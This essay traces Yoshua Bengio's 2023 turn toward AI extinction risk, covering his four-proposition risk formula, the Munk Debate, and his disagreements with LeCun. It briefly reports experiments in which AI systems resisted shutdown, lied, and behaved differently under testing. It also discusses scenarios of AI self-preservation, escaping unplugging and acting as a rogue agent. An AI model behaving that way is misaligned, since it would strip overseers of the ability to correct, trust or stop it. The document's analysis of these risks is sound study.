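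Most of these aims are worth pursuing anyway, but they are a weak defence against rogue AI. Bengio would soon put superhuman AI 5 to 20 years away, and nobody has a plan to abolish war in that time. When one attacker is enough, restricting access to AI also helps much more than making people somewhat kinder. In the earlier invented example, if social reform halved each person's chance of giving a genocidal order, the chance that at least one of a million people would give one would fall only from 63% to 39%. Limiting access to a thousand people would reduce it to 0.1%.

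Bengio noted that the risk of any individual destroying the world had led some people to consider a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance of every citizen, and cited Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He rejected the idea because it would destroy democracy and because he did not think it would work. He argued that a government with both a powerful AI and all political power would concentrate on keeping them, as authoritarian governments have always done, and would neglect preventing catastrophes. He added in the FAQ that such governments lack checks on their mistakes and can easily come to believe, for example, that the ruling clique would be safe from an accident with AI.

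Bengio preferred monitoring dangerous activities to monitoring whole populations. Democracies already regulate weapons, monitor large flows of money and restrict human cloning without becoming police states, and he thought they could supervise the most powerful AI in the same way. This is reasonable as long as dangerous AI requires rare and expensive equipment. But he had warned in the May essay that if hardware kept getting cheaper and open-source models kept improving, any hacker might one day be able to run such a system.

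## The extinction statement and the risk calculation, May and June 2023

On 30 May 2023, eight days after Bengio posted his essay on rogue AI, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, which he had signed. The 22-word statement reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The list of signatories began with Hinton and Bengio, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people had signed by the day of release, but LeCun had not. The organisers' *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell, AI professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. It notes that no leader of Meta,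 LeCun's employer, had signed.

Bengio's former student David Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the statement had been his initiative. He said that human extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", so that people who worried in private would learn how many eminent colleagues worried too. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

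The pause letter was several hundred words long and called on particular companies to stop particular work for at least six months. It named many fears, from propaganda to job losses, but never used the word "extinction". The new statement used that word but did not call on anyone to take specific action. Hendrycks said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" to dilute the message. This is surely why the heads of the leading laboratories could sign it and still approve the training of larger models.

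### What Bengio's signature meant

By signing, Bengio publicly accepted that AI might wipe out humanity and that governments should treat this as seriously as nuclear war. This was a real step from April, when he still put nearer dangers first. But his signature did not commit him to a probability, date or policy, or even to putting extinction first, since the statement placed it "alongside" other risks. Krueger has since gone further, titling his 2026 essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*.

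Some signatories did not believe that extinction was a serious prospect. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, agreed that AI belonged "in the same bucket", and paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He concluded, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." Karina Vold, a philosopher who also signed, told Mannie it was "much more likely that everything's going to be fine". Her view is at least consistent with the statement, since someone can think nuclear war improbable and still want governments to work hard to prevent it.

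Two days after the statement's release, in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, Bengio explained his own reasons for signing. He said that ChatGPT had surprised him and that he had shortened his forecast. He also said that a small organisation, a terrorist or an army might use a very capable system without the right safety mechanisms. He admitted that "we don't fully understand how these scenarios can unfold", and gave no probability.

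That autumn he told Garrison Lovely of Obsolete that extinction was a "hopefully, unlikely event" at the extreme end of a spectrum. He preferred the phrase "loss of control", and compared it to losing control of an animal, which may do a little damage or a lot depending on how powerful it is. His worry was therefore broader than the statement, because it included outcomes that most people would survive.

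### Four propositions and a formula

Bengio took up the missing probability on 24 June, in the FAQ on catastrophic risks. He opened by saying that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He thought people would judge the danger better if they considered a chain of well-defined events, so he asked experts to put a probability on each of four propositions:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
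- B: If A is true, somebody will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: If A is true, somebody will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: Even if A is true and B or C happens, existing defensive measures will prevent a catastrophe.

All four assume that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way. The answer is therefore an estimate of the risk if governments do nothing, and a person who expects them to act can accept a high figure without despairing. Bengio combined the four probabilities like this:

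risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. It equals one minus the chance that neither happens, which is the chance that B does not happen multiplied by the chance that C does not. The last term is the chance that the defences fail.

Bengio did not publish his own values. If someone chooses 0.5 for PA, 0.3 for PB, 0.4 for PC and 0.7 for PD, the chance of neither B nor C is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, so the chance of at least one is 0.58. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.3, or about 8.7%. If they trusted society's defences more and set PD at 0.95, the risk would fall sixfold, to about 1.5%. If they were instead certain that somebody would give a malicious order, the risk would rise from 8.7% to only 15%.

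So much depends on D, the part of the argument Bengio had examined least in his May essay. AI researchers are also not especially qualified to judge it, since it depends on the strength of cybersecurity, public health and the police. Bengio noted that the poll requires several kinds of expertise. According to Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers found that a majority saw a 5% chance of an existential threat, with wide disagreement about the nature of the risks. That figure alone does not show whether the respondents doubted that superhuman AI was coming or trusted the world to cope with it.

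The formula also treats B and C as independent once A is true, so learning that one had happened wouldn't change the probability of the other. They probably aren't independent, because letting anyone use a superhuman system would lead to more malice and more carelessness. In the first example, if B happened only when C did, the chance of at least one would be 0.4 and the risk 6%. If the two never happened together, the figures would be 0.7 and 10.5%. Bengio called his formula approximate, and assuming independence distorts the result much less than a wrong guess about D would.

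Because nobody knows the four probabilities, Bengio recommended averaging their product over a distribution of possible values, such as the answers from a poll of experts. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying the averages can give a very different result, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. The two methods would give the same result if people were unsure about only one of the four numbers.

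An optimist might give A a 20% chance, B or C a 30% chance, and the failure of the defences a 5% chance, while a pessimist might give 90%, 90% and 70%. The optimist's risk is then 0.3% and the pessimist's about 57%, for an average of 28.5%. Averaging their answers before multiplying gives only about 12%, a figure based on moderate probabilities that neither of them believes. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from the possibility that the pessimist is right, which Bengio thought people should keep in mind.

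The answers are likely to be correlated, because if alignment turns out to be very hard, people are more likely to build misaligned systems by accident and less likely to have trustworthy AI to defend them.

### Whether a thousandfold cut in access cuts the risk as much

After the formula, Bengio remarked that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". He didn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed for malicious users. If N people have access and each has a probability p of giving a catastrophic order, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N times p is small, this is very nearly N times p, so cutting the number of users by a factor of 1,000 reduces the risk by almost the same factor.

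In the earlier example of a million users with a one-in-a-million chance each, the fall from 63% to 0.1% is about 630-fold, so his remark is roughly right. But if each user's chance were one in ten thousand, a million users would include about a hundred who give the order, and it would be practically certain that somebody will. Cutting the number of users to a thousand would still leave a 9.5% chance, only about a tenfold reduction, because most of the attackers removed would be surplus when one is enough.

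The remark also leaves out proposition C. Limiting the number of users does little to stop a laboratory from making a misaligned system by mistake, because the laboratory keeps its access. If PC stays at 0.4 while PB falls from 63% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one of B and C falls only from 78% to 40%, so the overall risk is roughly halved. To get close to a thousandfold reduction, governments would also have to cut the number of developers or make them far more careful. However, good screening would remove many of the most dangerous users, and then the restriction would help more than these figures suggest.

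### Waiting, isolating and unplugging

Bengio wrote the rest of the FAQ as a dialogue with a sceptic, and many of the sceptic's suggestions amount to reasons to be confident in D.

The sceptic suggests waiting to fix the problems of powerful AI until people understand it, and asks whether anybody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio said he "used to think exactly like this", but now that ChatGPT had over 100 million users, he thought AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He conceded that it is hard to regulate something that doesn't exist yet, but pointed out that people had proposed controls on atomic power as early as the 1910s, and that rules on biological agents can work without naming the exact pathogen. Governments could likewise require licences, audits and tests of what a model can do, whatever its design.

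He also mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, a standard problem in technology policy. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are obvious, too many people depend on it. The dilemma is a good argument against doing nothing, but it is a weaker response to people who doubt that early rules will work, since inspectors can test only for dangers that someone has already imagined.

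The sceptic then argued more simply that people who realise an AI system isn't safe shouldn't build it. Bengio replied that people may be greedy or malicious, may not realise the danger, or may knowingly take an excessive risk. His example was the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, which physicists carried out although some had worried that it would ignite the atmosphere.

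The Trinity physicists were more careful than this suggests. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* explains that they understood the relevant physics well enough to estimate the danger by theory alone. Hans Bethe had calculated that igniting the atmosphere was almost certainly impossible, according to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*. The comparison makes AI look worse, because nobody has a theory from which to make the equivalent calculation. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Max Tegmark later demanded that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence, which he called the "Compton constant". For now, any such number would rest on judgement, as Bengio's poll did.

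The sceptic also proposes air gapping, which means keeping a system on computers with no outside connection. Bengio thought this might help, but an isolated system is useful only if people can talk to it, and people can be persuaded. Companies also make money by connecting their products to as many customers as possible. This is the hardest objection to get around, since it doesn't depend on the system manipulating anyone. Others were already letting Auto-GPT act on the internet, and someone might also steal a system's code and parameters and run it elsewhere. In a postscript, Bengio added that an owner might give a system internet access and a bank account so that it could do more for him.

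Bengio doubted that people could unplug a dangerous AI, though he wrote that "it would be great if we could". The AI might gain power quickly or without anyone noticing, have copies on other machines, or have users who depend on it. He took these reasons from an overview by Oliver Sourbut, who had commented on the draft. Switching the AI off would also not end an attack if it had already released something that spreads on its own, such as a computer virus or a biological weapon.

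These obstacles are not equally likely. A very large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where it can copy itself. Dependence is much more plausible, because companies and governments already hesitate to switch off ordinary computer systems with known faults, and it requires no survival instinct. Bengio has continued to worry about machines developing such an instinct too, and in October 2025 he warned of machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

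### Defence by other AI systems

A more fundamental objection is that the defenders will have advanced AI too. When the Center for AI Safety posted its summary of Bengio's May essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote that his argument was missing a step, because a rogue AI would have to defeat a humanity assisted by other superhuman or nearly superhuman systems, not just the humanity of 2023. The commenter called this the most common objection among sceptics who accept that human-level AI is likely.

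The commenter also suggested three ways Bengio might repair the argument. Alignment might be so hard that nobody can build a trustworthy defender. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a modest intelligence could destroy the world, while only a far greater one could protect it. Or responsible laboratories might obey a limit on capability that a reckless one ignores.

The objection applies to the formula as well. Proposition D concerns "existing defensive measures", while proposition A allows ten years for the attacker's technology to arrive. Someone who takes the wording literally will set the AI of 2033 against the defences of 2023 and get a higher risk than someone who expects the defences to improve. In the worked example, the literal reading could give 8.7% instead of 1.5%.

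Bengio accepted much of this, including that many varied, safe AI systems "of comparable intelligence" should help counter a rogue one, and that they could detect new pathogens, fraud and cyberattacks. But he thought people would probably have to solve alignment first, and he didn't consider defence by AI a "silver bullet". He noted that existing cybersecurity is meant to stop one carefully written piece of hostile code at a time, whereas an AI could launch many different ones at once. By the autumn he thought defensive AI was indispensable. He told Obsolete that if North Korea had a system with superhuman hacking skills, the only protection would be to have AI systems of one's own that were expert in cyber defence.

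His main answer was the scenario that worried him most, in which a single developer finds a better algorithm, trains it with the enormous computing power already available, and gets a system far more intelligent than any other. At that moment no comparable AI would exist to defend anyone, and the developer would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He wanted such a developer to follow very strict procedures, such as having a committee decide what to ask the system in its first tests.

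This answers the objection if progress can come in a jump. The evidence on that was mixed in 2023. Bengio believed that GPT-4 improved mostly because of scale, which rivals could copy by spending more money, and that suggests several companies would stay close together in a race. But he also thought that minor changes to the algorithms might close the rest of the gap to human intelligence, and rivals would find those changes harder to copy if they were kept secret.

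The answer doesn't fit the poll well, though. Proposition A concerns a system that a midsize company can afford. Unless the technology becomes cheap almost at once, the richest companies and governments will already have had superhuman AI for some time, and could have used it to prepare. A world with a million possible attackers probably also has many defenders. In the sudden-jump scenario, there are no comparable defenders, but there is only one group to watch. The two dangers call for somewhat different precautions, but the formula combines them.

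### The case for precaution

The sceptic argues that extinction is so uncertain and so far off that rational people should ignore it. Bengio agrees that a risk should be weighed by its uncertainty, but insists that the size of the harm must count too. He calls this weighing "this repugnant harm calculation". A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths, and very few policies would prevent that many.

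Bengio distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain", arguing that if a scenario is broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, the sensible response is to investigate the details. He told Obsolete that people have no choice but to speculate, because there are no past human extinctions from which to collect statistics. He looked for measures that people would not regret if the danger proved imaginary, and described regulation as "a kind of insurance policy".

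However, if vast harm justified action even at a tiny probability, governments would have to prepare for every far-fetched scenario anyone could invent in which everybody dies. Bengio avoided this problem by saying that many experts considered the chance "far from negligible". His case therefore depends on the probability, which is based on the answers to his poll, and those answers are still opinions even when carefully averaged. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as it would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

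The insurance argument supports modest precautions much better than drastic ones, because precautions can also do harm. Some of that harm could be catastrophic, such as the surveillance state that Bengio had rejected in May. Registering and auditing the largest models is worth doing whether the risk is 8.7% or 1.5%. A worldwide ban on powerful AI is harder to justify at the lower figure, because it would also delay medical and scientific benefits, and it might fail.

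Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan criticised the statement's ranking of priorities the day after its release. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, more pressing harms deserved more weight. This was an uncomfortable choice for the chief executives who signed. Bengio could avoid this choice because he thought the danger was some years away and that preparing for it would also take years.

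In his August essay, Bengio told the story of Fermi and Szilard. Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and it happened in Chicago in December 1942. The story persuades partly because of that outcome, since most events with a 10% chance don't happen and people rarely tell stories about them.

As precautions, Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results secret and, fearing a German bomb, helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to support research on chain reactions. That letter was an early step towards the American bomb. In the interview for Obsolete, Lovely raised a similar pattern with Bengio, in which people worry about the risks of AI, decide that somebody is going to build it anyway, and set out to build it first.

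## How other researchers and critics responded

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind at almost the same time as Bengio, and resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, told the Canadian outlet The Hub that June that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier (Griffiths, 2023). According to LeCun, Hinton had thought human-level intelligence might be 50 or 100 years away, and now thought it was perhaps 20. LeCun's account is second-hand and he disagreed with Hinton, but the change he described is much the same as Bengio's.

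Hinton and Bengio differed more about the reasons and the remedy. Hinton put most weight on the advantages of digital hardware, chiefly that identical copies of a network can pool what they learn. Bengio accepted this argument and referred readers of his June FAQ to it, but his own forecast depended more on his belief that researchers would soon work out system 2 reasoning.

Hinton wanted to make superhuman machines benevolent, whereas Bengio hoped to build machines that had no goals. In the FAQ, Bengio was "quite confident" that people could build safe and useful superhuman "oracles", which only answer questions, if they were willing to do without AI agents. Hinton's plan requires somebody to solve alignment, but getting companies and armies to give up agents they badly want, as Bengio's plan requires, may be just as hard. The two had also disagreed about the six-month pause.

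### LeCun's view that safety is an engineering problem

LeCun took the opposite view, calling the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

LeCun stayed calm partly because ChatGPT had not surprised him. He told Griffiths that the public notices progress when a product comes out, whereas researchers had seen the important advances two or three years earlier. He granted that very large models had some unexpected properties. Bengio knew the same research but was astonished. LeCun didn't mention any earlier forecast of his own, so his lack of surprise may partly reflect hindsight.

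LeCun's main argument was that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. He said that asking for safe human-level AI in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer), switch them off when they misbehaved, and make them smarter step by step. He called the idea of a machine suddenly becoming superintelligent "science fiction". He also argued that if people found they could not build such machines safely, they would not build them.

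The history of aviation is less comforting than LeCun suggested. When he used the same comparison in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made flying safe. Still, each crash killed a limited number of people, and engineers learned from it. LeCun's method works if AI systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. That might not happen in the scenario Bengio fears most, in which one developer's better algorithm produces a sudden jump in intelligence.

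LeCun also gave Griffiths an example of people abandoning a dangerous technology. In the 1950s, he said, people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the American government funded Project Orion, a plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. He said people gave up both because spreading nuclear material everywhere was too dangerous. But Orion would have flown by setting off atomic bombs behind the ship, and a 1963 treaty banning such explosions in the atmosphere and in space helped end the project. The example therefore supports Bengio's view, that governments have to set limits, at least as well as it supports LeCun's trust in engineers.

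LeCun expected market forces to help. He said people would not want dangerous machines, so only someone with bad intentions would have an incentive to build them. David Krueger answered in a LessWrong comment that safety from extinction is a common good, so companies "should be expected to undersupply it". A customer will pay for an assistant that doesn't delete files, but has little reason to pay extra to reduce a danger that everyone on Earth shares.

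As he had in 2019, LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans, baboons and chimpanzees compete for rank because they evolved in hierarchical groups, he said, while orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, and the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. Bengio replied in the FAQ that a machine could do harm without such a desire. Humans have helped drive more than 900 species to extinction in the past 500 years, mostly without meaning to, and an agent might seek power simply because power helps with its task. LeCun's argument works well against the fear, familiar from films, of a machine that wants to dominate, but it doesn't address harm that is unintended or power sought for the sake of a task.

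LeCun thought that people with good intentions would have better AI than malicious users because they are more numerous and better funded. He noted that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. But moderation is easier than the problems Bengio had in mind. Defenders against an engineered disease might have to succeed every time, while a social media company controls its platform and a few missed posts do limited damage.

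LeCun told Griffiths that language models that write one word after another, as current chatbots do, are "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that better systems would replace them within five years, by June 2028. He preferred a design that would plan its actions and be unable to produce an output that broke its built-in rules. He told TIME that Hinton and Bengio could not imagine how to make such systems safe, but that he had thought about it for years. Yet he told Griffiths of his design, "we haven't built. So we don't know if it works", and a moment later said that he had a solution and was therefore not worried.

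Bengio objected to built-in objectives because a measure that seems to capture what people care about often stops doing so once a powerful system maximises it (Goodhart's law). LeCun's design would guarantee that the machine followed its rules, but somebody would still have to write rules that covered everything that could go wrong.

### Whether LeCun shared the forecast

Bengio cited LeCun in support of his timetable. He told Griffiths that "many experts, including Yann LeCun and Geoff Hinton", thought AI smarter than people could come in a few years. In his US Senate testimony a month later, he again listed LeCun among those with the shorter forecast.

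LeCun's own statements only partly support this. In his interview with Griffiths he gave no date, and said that researchers were missing essential components and had not yet invented the right architecture. Max Tegmark, whom Griffiths also interviewed, believed LeCun had "shortened his timelines a bit, but he should speak for himself". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun was later optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, though probably through designs other than language models, which he thinks lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026 he sounded more cautious, saying that human-level AI was still years away and that expectations were "overblown", according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026).

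Bengio was roughly right that LeCun thought human-level AI might come within two decades, but "just a few years" was Bengio's own early estimate, and nothing LeCun said that day supports attributing it to him. They also disagreed about how researchers would get there. Bengio thought the remaining pieces could be added to existing models, while LeCun expected people to replace those models first. Their partial agreement still helps Bengio, because a sceptic who says that human-level AI is too distant to worry about cannot cite LeCun in support.

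### The Munk Debate, 22 June 2023

Griffiths recorded his interviews just before a public debate in Toronto, which he also moderated. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

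Bengio's main point was the argument about access from his May essay. He told Griffiths that once AI smarter than humans is widely available, it is "almost certain" that some people will misuse it in ways that could lead to major catastrophes. He said he would be worried even if such AI took 20 years to arrive, since governments had spent decades doing little about climate change.

Tegmark listed three ways AI might wipe people out: rogue AI, malicious users, and competition, which he considered the most obvious and the least discussed. If machines do every job better, companies that keep human workers or chief executives will lose to those that don't, as will armies that keep human generals. People would end up with no control and no economic value, even if no machine attacked them. LeCun replied in the debate that AI would always be docile and would make people stronger, according to von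 Wendt's (2023) LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (existential risk).

Mitchell disputed the premise that such machines were coming soon. She argued that much of what humans know comes from having a body and acting in the world, and that a model trained on text can't learn this knowledge because nobody writes it down. She also thought people attribute goals to anything that talks. Her example was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out machines, and had lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. She told Griffiths that when she looked into the story, she found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in.

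This correction was fair, because the story made GPT-4 seem more independent than it was. But it covers only one model in one test, and the motion was about research and development, which includes future systems. Mitchell thought only malicious users could plausibly cause a disaster. She expected society to withstand even that, because complex societies have many layers of protection against a sudden shock.

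LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with their opponents. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it would not arrive that soon. LeCun's position also sits awkwardly with opposing the motion. If AI will be safe because engineers will work hard to make it safe, then it does pose a threat, which their work removes. Bengio was asking people to recognise the danger so that they would fund and regulate that work.

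LeCun compared the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI to that of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe at more than 10%. Von Wendt first gave Bengio's estimate as 10% to 50%, but Bengio corrected him in the comments. That range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not extinction. It came from a show of hands Bengio had requested at a reinforcement learning workshop, where most of the researchers knew little or nothing about AI safety.

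Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The first result announced afterwards was 61% to 39%. The voting system had failed at the end of the evening, so people voted later by email, and the organisers put the final result at 64% to 36%. Under the rules, the side that gains support wins, so Munk Debates records a three-point swing and a victory for LeCun and Mitchell.

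How many people voted by email is unknown, and those who did may not have been typical of the audience. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen people had answered, chance alone could have moved the result by about three points. Von Wendt wondered whether the real shift was larger, because the audience members visible in the video were almost evenly split when they raised their hands. A week later, Munk Debates (2023) posted a summary of The Hub's report that said only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote measured only the net change. If 10% of the audience had abandoned the motion and 7% had come round to it, the swing would also have been three points. The safest conclusion is that about two-thirds of the audience believed in the threat when they arrived, and that neither side changed the overall balance of opinion very much.

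### Present harms

Mitchell also argued in the debate that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had made this objection in March, after the pause letter cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They considered both AI utopias and AI apocalypses a distraction, and wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing with automated systems, including exploiting workers and concentrating power.

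Bengio called this "a very important point" in the FAQ. He noted that he had campaigned on AI ethics for years, and that a small, unrepresentative group, often white men with computer science degrees from rich countries, controlled much of the field. But he denied that people had to choose between addressing current harms and future ones. He wrote that nobody ignores future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that both kinds of danger require many of the same measures, such as audits, tests for potential harm and independent oversight. He also thought discrimination by AI was a case of misalignment, because the system does not do what society wants.

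The two sets of concerns partly overlap. An agency that audits the largest models could test them for both bias and dangerous capabilities. But much of the harm that worries Gebru and Bender comes from ordinary software used to decide who gets a job interview or a welfare payment, which rules for the most powerful systems wouldn't cover. A government that can fund only one new agency has to decide which of these problems to prioritize.

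Bengio also wrote that media coverage of existential risk had done more to speed up regulation, and so to help with current harms, than any earlier effort, citing recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak. His evidence in June 2023 showed that politicians were talking about AI, but not that they would write rules against discrimination. His claim that addressing existential risk and addressing current harms did not have to compete was better supported, since a legislature that had never discussed AI would not have passed those rules either.

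### The charge of hype

A related criticism was that fear of AI helped the companies selling it. Mitchell told Griffiths that it is "great marketing" to say your system is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Griffiths replied that such talk had certainly helped some share prices. According to DailyAI, LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran three of the leading laboratories, of "massive corporate lobbying". He suspected that they were exaggerating the danger to influence regulators.

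Bengio included the objection as the last question in the FAQ. He replied that he was not sure superhuman AI was only a few years away and hoped it was decades away. He pointed out that more than 100 professors had signed the extinction statement and that most professors have no AI company to promote. He accepted that badly designed rules could increase the power of a few companies, and said that the policy had to prevent this.

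The motives of the chief executives matter less than this argument suggests. If a company benefits from a warning, people should look harder at the evidence for it, but the warning can still be true. LeCun's criticism of the laws that might follow is stronger, because a large company can afford licences and audits that would ruin a small one, and Bengio shared that worry.

In 2023 LeCun treated Amodei's and Altman's warnings as a commercial strategy, but in 2026 he thought that Amodei believed what he was saying and that the warnings were hurting the industry. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called Amodei "completely deluded" and described the two executives telling people that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He blamed effective altruism, which he called "super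 toxic", for much of the fear inside the laboratories. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist.

### Open source

LeCun argued in the Munk Debate that AI should be open source, so that anyone could download, study and change it. His employer at the time, Meta, was releasing the parameters of its language models. Supporters of openness say it lets outsiders find faults, prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, and gives the public the means to defend itself. An imaginary critic in the FAQ added that governments would never let a foreign company give their citizens a superhuman assistant whose workings they couldn't inspect.

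This objection was probably the most personal for Bengio, who had taken the openness of science for granted all his life. He quoted Hinton's question, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?", but argued for a narrower restriction than it suggests. He wanted researchers to go on sharing results and code in every area that does not endanger the public. He thought specialised AI was much safer by nature, and that governments should speed up its use for the social good. In his view, only superhuman systems that nobody had shown to be safe needed to be kept from general use, and their developers should not publish the code, the parameters or some of the engineering tricks behind them.

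Bengio told Griffiths that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, so he mainly had later systems in mind. He wrote that everyone should share in the profits from superhuman AI but that its ownership should be restricted. He wanted neutral international organisations to develop the most powerful systems. He compared them to a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

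Critics said this secrecy would slow down the good side too, while criminals and hostile states carried on. Bengio agreed that it would, but he expected an outlaw project to be slower still, because it would have to work in secret, probably with less money and fewer leading scientists. That is plausible for a criminal gang, but much less so for a large country that refuses to sign a treaty.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor analogy for general-purpose models, since ordinary people have many uses for a chatbot but no peaceful use for a bomb. The best argument for Bengio's restriction is that a release is permanent. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs on its own computers, it can fix or withdraw it, but it can't recall a file that a million people have downloaded. The weakest part of his plan was the international organisation. Without one, keeping the best models secret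 leaves them with the few companies whose power he had been warning about since before ChatGPT.

### The reaction of safety writers

People who had long worried about extinction welcomed Bengio's support. Tegmark told Griffiths that his pessimism came largely from how flippant researchers had been about the risk. He found it "extremely encouraging" that Bengio, Hinton and the heads of the laboratories had now said publicly that AI might cause extinction.

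They were less happy with how Bengio argued. Von Wendt, who described himself as heavily biased, had expected an easy victory in Toronto and called the result "an unpleasant surprise". He thought Bengio and Tegmark's arguments were hard to follow for people hearing them for the first time, while "people have always been afraid of technology" is familiar to everyone. He thought they should have introduced instrumental goals at the start and returned to the idea whenever LeCun said a machine would have no reason to do harm. He also suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, to make Bengio look moderate.

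One commenter regretted a missed chance to answer Mitchell's claim that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what people really wanted. Bengio answered it in the FAQ two days after the debate, writing that a machine may understand and not care. Krueger thought Bengio's side should have told the audience at the start how little it had to prove. The motion said only that AI poses a threat, which can be true even if catastrophe is unlikely.

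Another commenter, a sceptic, thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that LessWrong had become an echo chamber, but came away taking Bengio more seriously. The commenter already knew the opponents' arguments and thought Bengio had made a few good points: language models work better than most people had expected, so society has less time to adapt, and nobody can prepare for a risk without first acknowledging it. These points don't depend on the theory of instrumental goals that von Wendt wanted Bengio to explain.

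### Bengio and LeCun from the Facebook argument to 2026

In October 2023, LeCun asked experts on Facebook to speak up if they did not believe AI posed an extinction threat, and Bengio argued with him in the comments, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*. They still disagree in public, but their debate has partly shifted from whether AI is dangerous to what people should build instead.

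By January 2026 Bengio had become more hopeful. He told Fortune (2026) that his work at LawZero had made him "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. His team was researching what he calls Scientist AI, which builds on the AI Scientists he proposed in May 2023.

He presented the idea in February at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he began with laboratory experiments in which advanced systems had tried to resist shutdown, lied to achieve their goals, and behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. He argued that telling a machine to be helpful and harmless is not enough. A Scientist AI would make predictions as the laws of physics do, without regard to their consequences. A weather forecaster who wanted people to stay home might exaggerate the chance of rain, and Bengio wants an AI with no such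 motive.

LeCun replied in a post, which a personal blog copied under the title *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). "My recommendation is the exact opposite of Yoshua's," he wrote. He did not think a system without an objective could do anything useful. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but said this is because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted machines that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety limits they cannot break.

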